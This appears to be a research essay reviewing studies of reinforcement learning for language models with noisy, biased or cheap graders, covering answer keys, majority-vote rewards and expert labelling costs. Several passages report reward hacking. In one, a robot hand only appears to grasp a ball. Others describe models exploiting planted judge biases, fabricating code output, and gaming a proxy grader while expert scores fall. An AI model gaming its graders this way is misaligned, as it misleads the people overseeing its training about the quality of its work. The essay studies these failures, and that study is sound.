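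Bits also differ in value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can produce large gains within ten steps because its few bits concern success at the task, which is exactly what the developer wants. Most of the information in ordinary text has little to do with any one task. But the paper also accepts that a model needs a reasonable pass rate before reinforcement learning can begin, and that developers often have to raise it by training on examples of similar work.

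### Counting expert acts

The number of verdicts in a run can be a poor measure of how much work experts do, because a program can reuse one reference answer many times. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' single-problem run, it did so about two million times. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects improved it more.

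Needing many more labels matters little in such cases. If a faulty program flips 40% of its verdicts at random, a developer can compensate by generating 25 times as many attempts and grading them with the same key, which takes more computing power but no more expert time. But extra attempts don't average out a mistake in the key itself.

Experts can't reuse one answer to grade every attempt at an open-ended task. In a run with 500 tasks and 100,000 attempts, they would write 500 answers if the tasks had definite answers, but grade 100,000 reports if the tasks called for research reports. If their grades were wrong 40% of the time, they would have to grade at least 2.5 million reports to match the run with accurate grades. A 40% error rate is plausible, since specialists in the *DeepFact* study misclassified 39% of the hidden test claims, although judging one claim is not the same as grading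 a whole report.

Research on saving labels does not always make this distinction. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) examines which 10% of a pool of problems a developer should pay to have labelled for GRPO. The budget is set in problems, which makes sense only if one label can grade every attempt at a problem. The method finds the hard problems by measuring how often the untrained model solves each problem in the pool, so someone must be able to check answers to all of them before choosing the 10%.

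### Evidence from supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model trains on examples labelled with the right answer. Each example has its own label, just as each open-ended output needs its own grade, so supervised learning experiments can test whether tolerating noise reduces the number of correct labels a model needs.

The handwritten-digit experiments in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) inspired some of the later optimism. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still classified 91% of new digits correctly.

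Rolnick and colleagues then varied the number of correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The number of correct labels needed rose slightly faster than the ratio of random to correct labels. They also found that removing correct labels did more harm than adding wrong ones.

The reasoning for why noise increases the number of labels needed predicts almost the same increase. If each correct label comes with k random ones, the signal per label falls to 1/(1 + k) of its original strength. The total number of labels must then grow in proportion to (1 + k)², and the number of correct ones in proportion to 1 + k. Going from 10 random labels per correct label to 50 should therefore multiply the number of correct labels needed by 4.6, and in the experiment it rose by a factor of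 about 5.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that, with evenly spread label noise, certain networks become as accurate as any classifier can be as the number of labels grows without limit. With two classes, this holds for any error rate below 50%, the same boundary as J = 0. Because the theorem only covers unlimited labels, it gives no reason to expect that a few will be enough.

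Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a choice closer to the one that developers face. They trained Llama-3-8B to answer two-way classification questions on a fixed budget. A correct label cost $1 and a label from a much smaller model cost 10 cents, both in pretend money. Llama trained on the cheap labels first and the correct ones afterwards. These were the best results at four budgets, averaged over three sets of questions:

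| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Cheap labels worked best on very small budgets, and a mixture of cheap and correct labels worked best on medium ones. With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels in the mixture were cheap, but about half of the money went on correct ones. Reaching the highest accuracy required buying only correct labels.

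This supports a moderate version of the optimists' case, because for some budgets a mix of a few good labels and many cheap ones worked better than either kind alone. Larger models also needed fewer good labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 to 1,024 correct labels brought out most of Llama-3-70B's ability but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples.

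The budgets understate the cost of the cheap labels, however, because the small model that produced them had been trained on 8,000 correct labels. At $1 each, those would have cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. This doesn't matter if a cheap source of labels already exists, but on a hard task experts may have to create one. Mallen and Belrose also describe their results as elicitation, and expect reinforcement learning to bring further difficulties, including rare rewards and the need to find good outputs.

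### What a cheaper grader is worth

Noise tolerance lets a developer replace an expensive grader with a cheaper, less accurate one. This saves money if the replacement's price multiplied by its label cost is below the expert's price. An expert who earns $31 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each output costs $7.75 per judgement. A judge with the error rates in the last row of the label-cost table would be worth up to about $2 per verdict at a pass rate of 50%, but only up to 9 cents at a pass rate of 1%. Many language models can read a short answer for less than 9 cents. At the 1% pass rate, though, the developer would also have to generate 90 times as many outputs as with the expert, and this could be the larger expense if each output is a long report.

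The saving also applies only to training. Hou used the same faulty verifier to choose the best of 32 answers the untrained model wrote for each problem. This selection found a right answer 77% of the time with a perfect verifier, 53% with 10% of verdicts flipped, and 29% with 30% flipped, which is not far above the 21% the model scored without selection. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, but choosing one answer relies on the few highest scores, where mistakes are concentrated. A developer who trains with a faulty verifier may therefore still need experts to decide which outputs to use. Rolnick and colleagues make the similar point that testing still requires examples checked by experts.

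Whether noise tolerance saves expert judgements depends most on J staying well above 0. The number of verdicts needed is proportional to 1/J², so a fall in J from 0.5 to 0.1 means about 25 times as many are needed. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. On the stronger model's outputs, its J can be no higher than 0.17, even if it never rejects a right output. J could also fall during a single training run, as the model's mistakes become harder to spot.

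The developer would have to keep checking J, and each check takes longer as correct outputs get rarer. If the pass rate stayed at 1%, experts would have to grade about 10,000 outputs to find 100 correct ones for each check, so ten checks would take as long as grading all 100,000 outputs in the run.

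## Whether expert mistakes on hard tasks behave like random noise

The label costs worked out so far assume that a verifier's errors are random. If experts repeat the same mistakes, grading more outputs won't cancel them out.

### Independent and repeated errors

Suppose a developer averages n verdicts, and each verdict's error has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is

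σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same. The n verdicts are therefore equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand verdicts are equivalent to just under ten independent ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44.

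The harm from an error also depends on whether it repeats across tasks. A wrong answer key causes misgrading only on its own task, while a grader who favours confident prose makes the same error on every task. Averaging over many tasks reduces the harm from wrong keys, as long as their errors are unrelated, but it doesn't reduce the harm from the grader's bias.

The networks in the handwritten-digit experiments tolerated so much noise because the random labels were spread evenly across all ten digits. With twenty random labels for every correct one, each digit gets about two random labels, so the correct digit has about three labels in total and every other digit has about two. If all twenty of the added labels for each 7 were 1 instead, the network would learn to classify 7s as 1s.

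People who work on AI safety have argued about whether biased ratings would do more than slightly lower a model's performance, given that a classifier can still work well despite so many wrong labels. Those who expect greater harm usually argue that human raters make regular, predictable errors. The best prediction of what a rater will approve includes those errors, so a model that gets better at winning approval may also get better at causing them. In an experiment that Amodei and colleagues described in 2017, people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball, and the robot learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

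Optimists respond that the robot learned everything from those ratings, whereas a language model learns mostly from human writing, and training on ratings then changes it only a little. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that training a model to write summaries with high predicted ratings improved the summaries at first. People liked them less only once the model had moved far from its starting point. Pessimists answer that a model also learns from human writing how to mislead people. The digit experiments can't settle this disagreement, because the outcome depends on which errors graders make and whether the model learns to exploit them during training.

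### Truly wrong answer keys

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues' model gained almost as much from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that eight were right. Some were valid alternatives to the one answer in the official key, and others were the official answer in a different format.

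Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and had another language model compare the supposedly wrong keys with these lists. They removed the 16.4% of keys judged correct, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. They inspected a final sample of 100 comparisons and found no mistakes.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Shao and colleagues had used, on the cleaned set of wrong keys. It finished 9.0 points below a model trained on correct keys on MATH-500, and 8.5 to 10.0 points below on two sets of competition problems. With Shao and colleagues' uncleaned keys, the gap on MATH-500 had been only 5.0 points. The model also did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. It therefore seems to have learned nothing from the wrong keys beyond the answer format, which fits the view that such gains come from drawing out abilities the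 model already has.

With more than one attempt per problem, the untrained model beat the one trained on wrong keys by up to 6.1 points. Training on correct keys instead increased the range of problems the model could solve. Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to the source of the wrong keys, which were the model's own mistakes. The model could match them easily, so it earned about two and a half times as much reward as it did with correct keys. Training made it more confident in errors it already tended to make.

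The average loss across the tests was only 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, compared with 9.8 points when all of them were. "Destructive" fairly describes the larger loss, but a developer might accept the smaller one. When half the keys were wrong, none of five modified training methods closed the gap, not even one that was given the true error rates to correct for.

Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes people had made in real work, using BIRD, a collection of plain-English questions, each paired with a database query that should answer it. They sampled 600 of its training examples and found errors in 372. One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it.

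They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected examples. Models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected examples, on a test set that other people had already corrected. This is some of the best evidence on real human errors, and the models were much larger than those in most noise experiments. But 62% of the original examples were wrong, so the result is better evidence about careless labelling than about occasional expert mistakes.

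### When a wrong key still gives right verdicts

Random answer keys can affect a model differently from random rewards. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answer keys with random answers, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. The same model had gained roughly 15 to 20 points when Shao and colleagues rewarded one attempt in a thousand at random.

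Both methods reward very few attempts, but they reward different ones. Random reward goes to right and wrong attempts at the same rate. A random key hardly ever matches the right answer, so nearly every reward goes to a wrong attempt and J falls slightly below zero. The attempts that match a random key may also be guesses more often than careful solutions, and if so, training would reinforce guessing.

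A wrong answer key can still produce mostly correct verdicts. Suppose that 5% of the attempts at a task are right, 15% give the same wrong answer as the key, and 80% give other wrong answers. Those other wrong answers correctly get no reward, so 80% of the verdicts are right, even though no right attempt earns a reward.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 questions by rewarding answers that matched the model's most common answer (the majority vote). At the start, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that they seldom matched a wrong majority answer, so most of them correctly received no reward. Zuo and colleagues conclude that a weaker model can receive more accurate rewards, because it makes more mistakes and its mistakes vary more.

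The 92% accuracy overstates how informative the rewards were. In the example above, J is −0.15/0.95, or about −0.16, even though 80% of the verdicts are right. For Zuo and colleagues' run, the same reasoning gives an average J of roughly 0.3. J is 1 on the 37% of questions with a right key. The errors all fall on the other 63%, where about 13% of the verdicts must be wrong and J must be slightly negative. If 8% of the verdicts had been wrong at random, J would have been 0.84.

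*TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a more extreme case. In its method, the model is given its rewards in its instructions instead of being retrained. On AIME 2024, only 16.6% of the majority answers were right, but 71.7% of the rewards were. By the same calculation, the average J was close to zero. The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of a verifier on hard tasks, because a verifier that rejected every answer would score well.

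Sampling more attempts doesn't always improve a majority-vote answer key. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority answer can be wrong. The program may have sampled too few attempts to find the model's most common answer, which more sampling would fix. Or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong, in which case more sampling wouldn't help.

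Training can also make wrong answers less varied. In a training run with majority-vote rewards that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. A likely reason is that the model increasingly gave the same wrong answer across its attempts at a problem.

### Which wrong keys do harm

A wrong key can mislead a model only if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the keys. In one set of runs, the wrong keys were strings the model would almost never write. In the other, they were wrong answers that the model had just given. The model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests before training and reached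 these scores afterwards:

| Share of wrong keys | Keys the model never gives | Keys the model has just given |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

A wrong answer key does little harm if the model never gives that answer, because every attempt gets a reward of 0 and the model just learns nothing from the task. If the model does sometimes give that answer, the reward reinforces the mistake. When 90% of the keys were wrong answers that the model does give, it ended below its starting score.

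In the middle column, 80 correct keys worked as well as 400, but this supports the optimists less than it seems to, because correct keys clearly helped only when nearly all the keys were right. Yang and colleagues also trained the model with majority-vote reward, which needs no keys, and it reached 36.9%. When 10% of the keys were wrong answers that the model had just given, the remaining 720 correct keys added only about a point to that score. Differences that small may be chance, but the drop from 44.5% to 38.2% is hard to dismiss.

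The right-hand column probably overstates the harm from real mistakes, because the researchers chose each wrong key from the model's current answers. An expert's wrong key stays fixed, and the model may stop giving that answer.

Early in training, the model's most common answers became more accurate even on problems with wrong keys. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the correct keys on other problems, which strengthen reasoning that the problems share. They used this improvement to repair keys automatically, without expert checks. When an answer kept getting more common and remained the most common one over several passes, the program made it the new key. With half the keys wrong in the harmful way, the average rose from 35.5% to 41.9%.

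The kind of mistake an expert makes therefore matters as well as the number of mistakes. If an expert miscopies a digit, the model will probably never give the same answer, so the main loss is one task. A misconception common in the field is more dangerous, because the model has read the same literature and may share it. But even shared errors need not ruin a training run. Rahman and colleagues' models tolerated 30% of answer keys being wrong, with the wrong answers taken from the models' own most common mistakes.

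### Errors that training can exploit

A wrong key affects one task, whereas a grader's bias can affect them all. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones on sums of long decimal numbers. They started with a perfect answer check and added one type of error at a time. They trained each model for 500 steps, with 256 attempts per step and new problems throughout. The models then gave the right answer to this share of new problems on a single attempt:

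| What the verifier gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a harmless stock word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
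| Accepts any answer with a word tied to a bad method | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended well short of its clean score when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because the model could learn to avoid the kinds of right answers the verifier rejected. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

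Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Learning plateaued because nearly all attempts earned the same reward. False positives triggered by the word tied to a bad method caused a collapse, in which the models began to write code they couldn't run and made up its output.

A check of J before training would have missed this. Suppose 10% of wrong answers contain a phrase that makes the verifier approve them. J is 0.9, far better than the 0.5 of a verifier that accepts half of wrong answers at random. But training makes the phrase more common, and once every answer contains it, the verifier approves everything and J is zero.

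Egashira and colleagues tested which features lead to a plateau and which to a collapse. For each feature, they averaged the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given the attempts containing it. A positive average means that attempts with the feature are more often right than the rest. They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase that earned approval. Common phrases with a negative average tended to cause collapse. Phrases with a positive average tended to cause a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Rare phrases with a negative average usually faded away and did no harm.

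A verifier that makes fewer errors could also do more damage. In one test, models did worse when the verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, than when it accepted both. Accepting only one side halved the range of errors, but it probably did more harm because it pushed every answer in the same direction. An expert panel that is always too generous to optimistic forecasts could have a similar effect.

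The results improved when the verifier made its mistake only some of the time. For the word that had caused collapse, an 80% chance of approval led to a long delay instead, and at 50% the models didn't exploit the error at all. Getting the sum right adds nothing if every answer with the word earns a reward, but if wrong answers with the word earn one only half the time, a right answer earns twice as much on average.

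Human graders are less consistent than a program, which gives some reason for optimism about them. If only half of the experts on a panel fall for a trick and the developer assigns outputs to them at random, the trick works only half the time. This protection is absent if a single AI judge grades every output or if all the experts share the weakness.

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether using a perfect verifier at some training steps would prevent these failures. When they used it at one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but the collapse still occurred. Using it at every second step prevented the collapse. In a run of 100,000 outputs, experts filling this role would have to grade 10,000 outputs at the lower frequency, which would take 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, or 50,000 at the higher frequency, which would take 12,500 hours. They would also have to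 be free of the cheap verifier's weakness.

In most of these runs, the model kept the feature that fooled the imperfect verifier and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The imperfect verifier then approved every attempt, so the model learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier. A developer in that position would pay for all the outputs, but the model would learn only from those the experts had graded.

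The task was simple and the researchers planted the errors, so the exact schedules may not apply elsewhere. But the pattern of delay, plateau and collapse recurred in a model with 32 billion parameters and with other training methods.

### Leaky software tests

Natural errors can be much less harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied short programming problems that come with about three tests each. These tests miss the same bugs every time. Another project has written about 105 more tests per problem. Before training, around 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

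Zhang registered the main comparison in advance. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B trained on 250 problems for 400 steps, in five runs with the original tests as verifier and five with the extra tests. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points. But on other problems, the models trained with the extra tests did only 0.2 points better, and the analysis ruled out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points.

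Zhang audited all 2,821 false rewards and found that about 48% had gone to programs with real bugs. Most of the others reflected faults in the extra tests or differences in convention. In 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the reinforcement in those groups went to programs that may have been wrong.

But the share of false rewards didn't grow during training, even when it was continued to 800 steps. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and the weak tests didn't correct them. The likely reason the false rewards did no harm is that a bug that gets past the tests for one problem doesn't help on the next, so, unlike a stock phrase, it gave the model no general trick to learn.

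This is only partly reassuring. The models improved by about two or three points with either set of tests, so a loss of 0.75 points could be around a third of the gain. Models of this size may also be too weak to find general tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. The models being trained learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer to find those less connected to the task.

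Before training, Zhang sampled only 16 programs per problem and ran both sets of tests on them. The results closely predicted which problems would produce false rewards. For an open-ended task, experts would have to replace the extra tests, but they might need to find the sources of false rewards only once.

### How graders err on hard tasks

The mistakes graders make on hard tasks determine whether expert oversight resembles the leaky tests or the stock phrase. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

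According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges in this study rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest. The share of wrong solutions that the judges caught did not vary consistently with difficulty.

False negatives do less harm than false positives when right answers are rare, but the judges' errors were not random. Judges tended to work out their own solution and compare the attempt with it. When Zhou and colleagues examined false rejections on hard problems, 39.1% involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. Such a judge works much like a wrong answer key, rejecting the right answer and possibly approving attempts that make the same mistake it did.

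Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, and equals (1 + J)/2. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65% even for the stronger judges, which gives a J of about 0.3. On hard logic problems, it was below 50%, so J was negative and the judges did worse than random guessing. The optimists' third premise, that some cheap verifier has a positive J even on a hard task, therefore failed on the logic problems.

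These judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would find many of the same problems easy. As models improve, fewer problems count as hard, but the mistakes also become harder to see. The judge whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% was checking solutions from a stronger model. Weak models contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, while strong ones more often make a single early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason from it consistently.

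Zhou and colleagues did not test people, but human experts could fail in the same way. Someone who checks a difficult argument against their own understanding will tend to reject a correct result that contradicts their beliefs and accept a polished argument that supports them. The robot hand example shows that people can approve work that only looks right, although those raters didn't need special expertise.

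Experts seem harder to fool than AI judges. On the hardest problems in Rao and colleagues' study, the mathematicians rejected at least twice the share of solutions that either language model did. Time and a second opinion also help. When Zhu and Kang corrected 372 database examples, they needed a third person to settle only two disagreements.

A developer can't tell from the *DeepFact* specialists' 39% error rate alone whether more specialists would help. Two specialists who err independently at that rate on true-or-false claims will agree about 52% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, they will always agree and still be wrong on 39% of the claims. A developer who measured only agreement would prefer the second pair. If the correlation between experts' errors were 0.3, no panel, however large, would be worth more than about three independent experts.

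## What happens when a few trusted judgements are mixed with cheap ones

A training run produces far more outputs than experts can grade, so a cheap verifier has to grade most of them. Since late 2025, several research groups have trained models on mixtures of trusted and cheap judgements. Their results range from no benefit to a twentyfold saving, depending mainly on how they used the trusted judgements.

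### Training with no outside check

Majority-vote reward is an obvious choice of verifier because it takes no expert time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests how long it keeps working by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the right answers and once with majority votes. Early in training, the model trained with majority votes did at least as well on three sets of competition problems as the one trained with right answers. Its answers to the same problem then agreed with each other more and more often, while its rewards became less accurate and its test scores fell.

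The researchers tuned the settings for this reward and for four others that also come only from the model, such as a reward for confidence. Nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

He and colleagues explain why with a formula. Suppose that training includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from the current model, and that the model adjusts fully to one round of majority-vote rewards. The odds that it gives the majority answer then become

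new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

With β at 1, an answer given in 40% of attempts at the start rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. A real update changes the share by less than this, but in the same direction each time. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the model becomes certain of whichever answer it preferred at the start. When the researchers trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence, it became surer of its original answer on 22 of them. On the other three, it switched from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

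In runs of 600 steps, the model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems but stayed stable with 32 or 128. He and colleagues suggest that when there are few problems, the model memorises the answers without changing its general behaviour much. With 32 problems, its scores on other tests rose even when nearly all of the majority answers were wrong, so that gain probably came from abilities it already had.

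Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing in majority-vote training also gained more from training on right answers. A developer could therefore use a short majority-vote run to decide which model is worth an expert's time. He et al. define collapse as the point where reward accuracy drops below 1%. Measuring that accuracy requires right answers, although they say the test needs none.

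The model can sometimes check its own work without collapsing if checking is much easier than solving. In one experiment, it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether it had succeeded. Its verdicts became less accurate around step 200 but recovered, and its true success rate kept rising. Anyone can check that kind of answer in seconds, but checking a research report takes much longer.

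### True labels for one task in five

If majority votes fail because wrong answers reinforce themselves, a few true answers might be enough to stop them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on the same 17,000 problems, with eight attempts at each, and allowed themselves true answers for 20% of the problems in each pass. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

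| Answers used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for the 20% where they matter most, majority votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| True answers for a predicted 20%, majority votes only where they look reliable | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
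| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Adding true answers for a randomly chosen 20% of the problems barely changed the scores. The 4B model gained 0.1 points over majority votes alone, and the other two models lost a little. The models did better when Wang, Lu and colleagues trained them on only the labelled 20%. Including the other 80% with majority-vote rewards therefore made the results worse in this experiment, even though majority votes alone had more than doubled the 4B model's score.

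A rough calculation shows why the errors outweighed the true answers. Suppose the majority vote is wrong on 40% of problems, and a developer obtains true answers for a random 20%. In every 100 problems, 12 of the 20 true answers go to problems where the vote was already right. The other 8 correct wrong votes, leaving 32 problems with wrong answers. Because GRPO standardizes the rewards in each group, a wrong vote also moves the model about as strongly as a true answer does. The remaining errors then spread as the model learns them. When the researchers gave every wrong vote a weight of zero, training became stable, which confirms that wrong votes caused the collapse.

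The table understates the damage, because Wang, Lu and colleagues judge each method by its best checkpoint and most of the runs collapsed later. A developer would need some trusted judgements just to know which checkpoint to keep.

### Choosing which answers to buy

Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the value of a true answer by how much it would change the advantages in a group:

gap = √[sum of (true advantage − majority-vote advantage)²]

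In one of their examples, two of the eight attempts give the most common answer, 3, and one gives the right answer, 6. When the attempts are scored by majority vote, the two that answered 3 each get an advantage of +1.73. When they are scored against the right answer, those two each get −0.38 and the attempt that answered 6 gets +2.65. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of eight advantages is 4.41.

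If the vote is right, the gap is 0, because the true answer would change nothing. The largest gap for eight attempts is 5.66, which occurs when a majority agree on a wrong answer and all the others are right. If no attempt is right, the gap is at most 2.83. The true answer then stops the model from learning a mistake, but there is no correct attempt to reinforce. The rule therefore gives expert answers lower priority on the hardest problems than on problems the model sometimes solves.

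Computing the gap requires the true answer, so a developer can't use it to decide which answers to buy. The table row with true answers "where they matter most" used the real gap and shows what perfect choice would achieve. For a practical version, Wang, Lu and colleagues trained two small networks during the run, using the true answers bought so far. The networks took as input how the eight answers were split, how long the attempts were, and the language model's internal activity.

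One network estimated whether each majority vote was right. For the two larger models, the program kept the 25% of votes that seemed most reliable and gave less weight to the more doubtful of these. The other network predicted the gap for the remaining problems. The program requested true answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of the total, and dropped the remaining 55%.

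The practical version beat perfect choice on all three models, even though its predictions were imperfect. The main difference is that it discarded doubtful votes, while perfect choice kept every vote it hadn't replaced. Discarding bad votes seems to matter at least as much as choosing the right problems for expert labels. Scores fell when the researchers discarded all the votes, or got true answers for a random selection of the doubtful problems, so both parts of the method helped.

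### The same method on puzzles the models mostly failed

The mathematics problems were of mixed difficulty, but Wang, Lu and colleagues also used logic puzzles that were hard for the models. In these puzzles, each of several people either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out who is who. The average scores were:

| Answers used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
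|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.8 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| Majority votes only | 3.6 | 26.3 | 9.4 |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority votes for the rest | 6.4 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| True answers for a predicted 20%, majority votes only where they look reliable | 21.0 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| True answers for all | 20.9 | 90.2 | 92.7 |

Choosing the true answers well mattered far more here than in mathematics. The 8B model ended below its starting score with the random mixture, but nearly matched full supervision with the chosen one. For the 1.7B model, the researchers set the share of majority votes to zero, so it learned only from chosen true answers, and it still matched the model trained on all the true answers.

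This is strong evidence that hard tasks don't always need a trusted label for every problem. But it doesn't support the idea that training can rely mostly on less trusted rewards, since the smallest model did best without any. The limit on trusted labels was also higher than it looks, because it applied to each pass separately. A program that chose different problems each time could have obtained trusted labels for up to 40% of the mathematics problems over two passes, and up to 60% of the puzzles over three.

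The trusted labels came from the datasets, not from experts. If the tasks had been research reports and every attempt had needed its own grade, labelling 20% of the 17,000 problems would have taken about 28,000 grades per pass, or 7,000 hours at 15 minutes per grade. Majority voting wouldn't work for reports, because no two give the same answer.

### Labelled tasks as a guide to unlabelled ones

In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that simple mixing adds little. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled problems, then added 3,000 unlabelled ones with a reward for confidence. The extra problems raised average accuracy by only 0.6 points.

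They did better by choosing unlabelled problems according to how the model learned. Each time through the data, their program records the model's pass rate on each labelled problem and, for each unlabelled problem, how often its attempts agree with the majority answer. Of the unlabelled problems, it then trains only on those whose record resembles the average for labelled ones. With this filter, the same 4,000 problems brought the model to 42.6%, 3.2 points above the 1,000 labelled problems alone.

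The filter assumes that right answers become more common in a different way from wrong ones. This must hold often enough to help, but a common mistake can also spread steadily through a model's attempts. The results imply that the 1,000 problems labelled with true answers would alone give a score of about 39.4%, slightly above the 38.3% that the best method without labels reached with 45,000 problems.

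With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored a model trained on 45,000 labelled problems, using less than a tenth as many labels. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved by 21 points when trained on random reward, so the result may be weak evidence about a model that has to learn something new. The labels were again answers from existing datasets.

A few labels can also be used to train a separate checker. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a few labelled samples to train a small classifier to judge whether a model's reasoning was valid. They then fine-tuned the model, without reinforcement learning, using only the reasoning that the classifier approved with high confidence as worked examples. The method needed both the classifier and the confidence filter, which again suggests that cheap judgements help only after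 the doubtful ones are removed.

### Teaching a cheap grader with written feedback

On open-ended tasks, a developer needs a grader that can judge outputs it has never seen. Ye and Benton taught such a grader with written feedback from an expert, and their experiments are the closest so far to what the optimists propose. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on given topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project, based on about 300 real proposals. The cheap grader, which Ye and Benton call a proxy, started as a copy of the model in training.

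Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored it out of 100. Training directly on these scores raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, which Ye and Benton treat as the full gain. Training on scores from an untaught proxy with the expert's instructions achieved 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans. After a few hundred steps, the proxy's scores kept rising while the expert's fell, because the model had learned to produce whatever the proxy scored highly.

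Ye and Benton first tried to teach the proxy through its instructions. They had a strong model write a grading guide from ten of the expert's critiques. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded 100 outputs. When the expert's scores fell, the researchers stopped training, collected fresh critiques and wrote a new guide.

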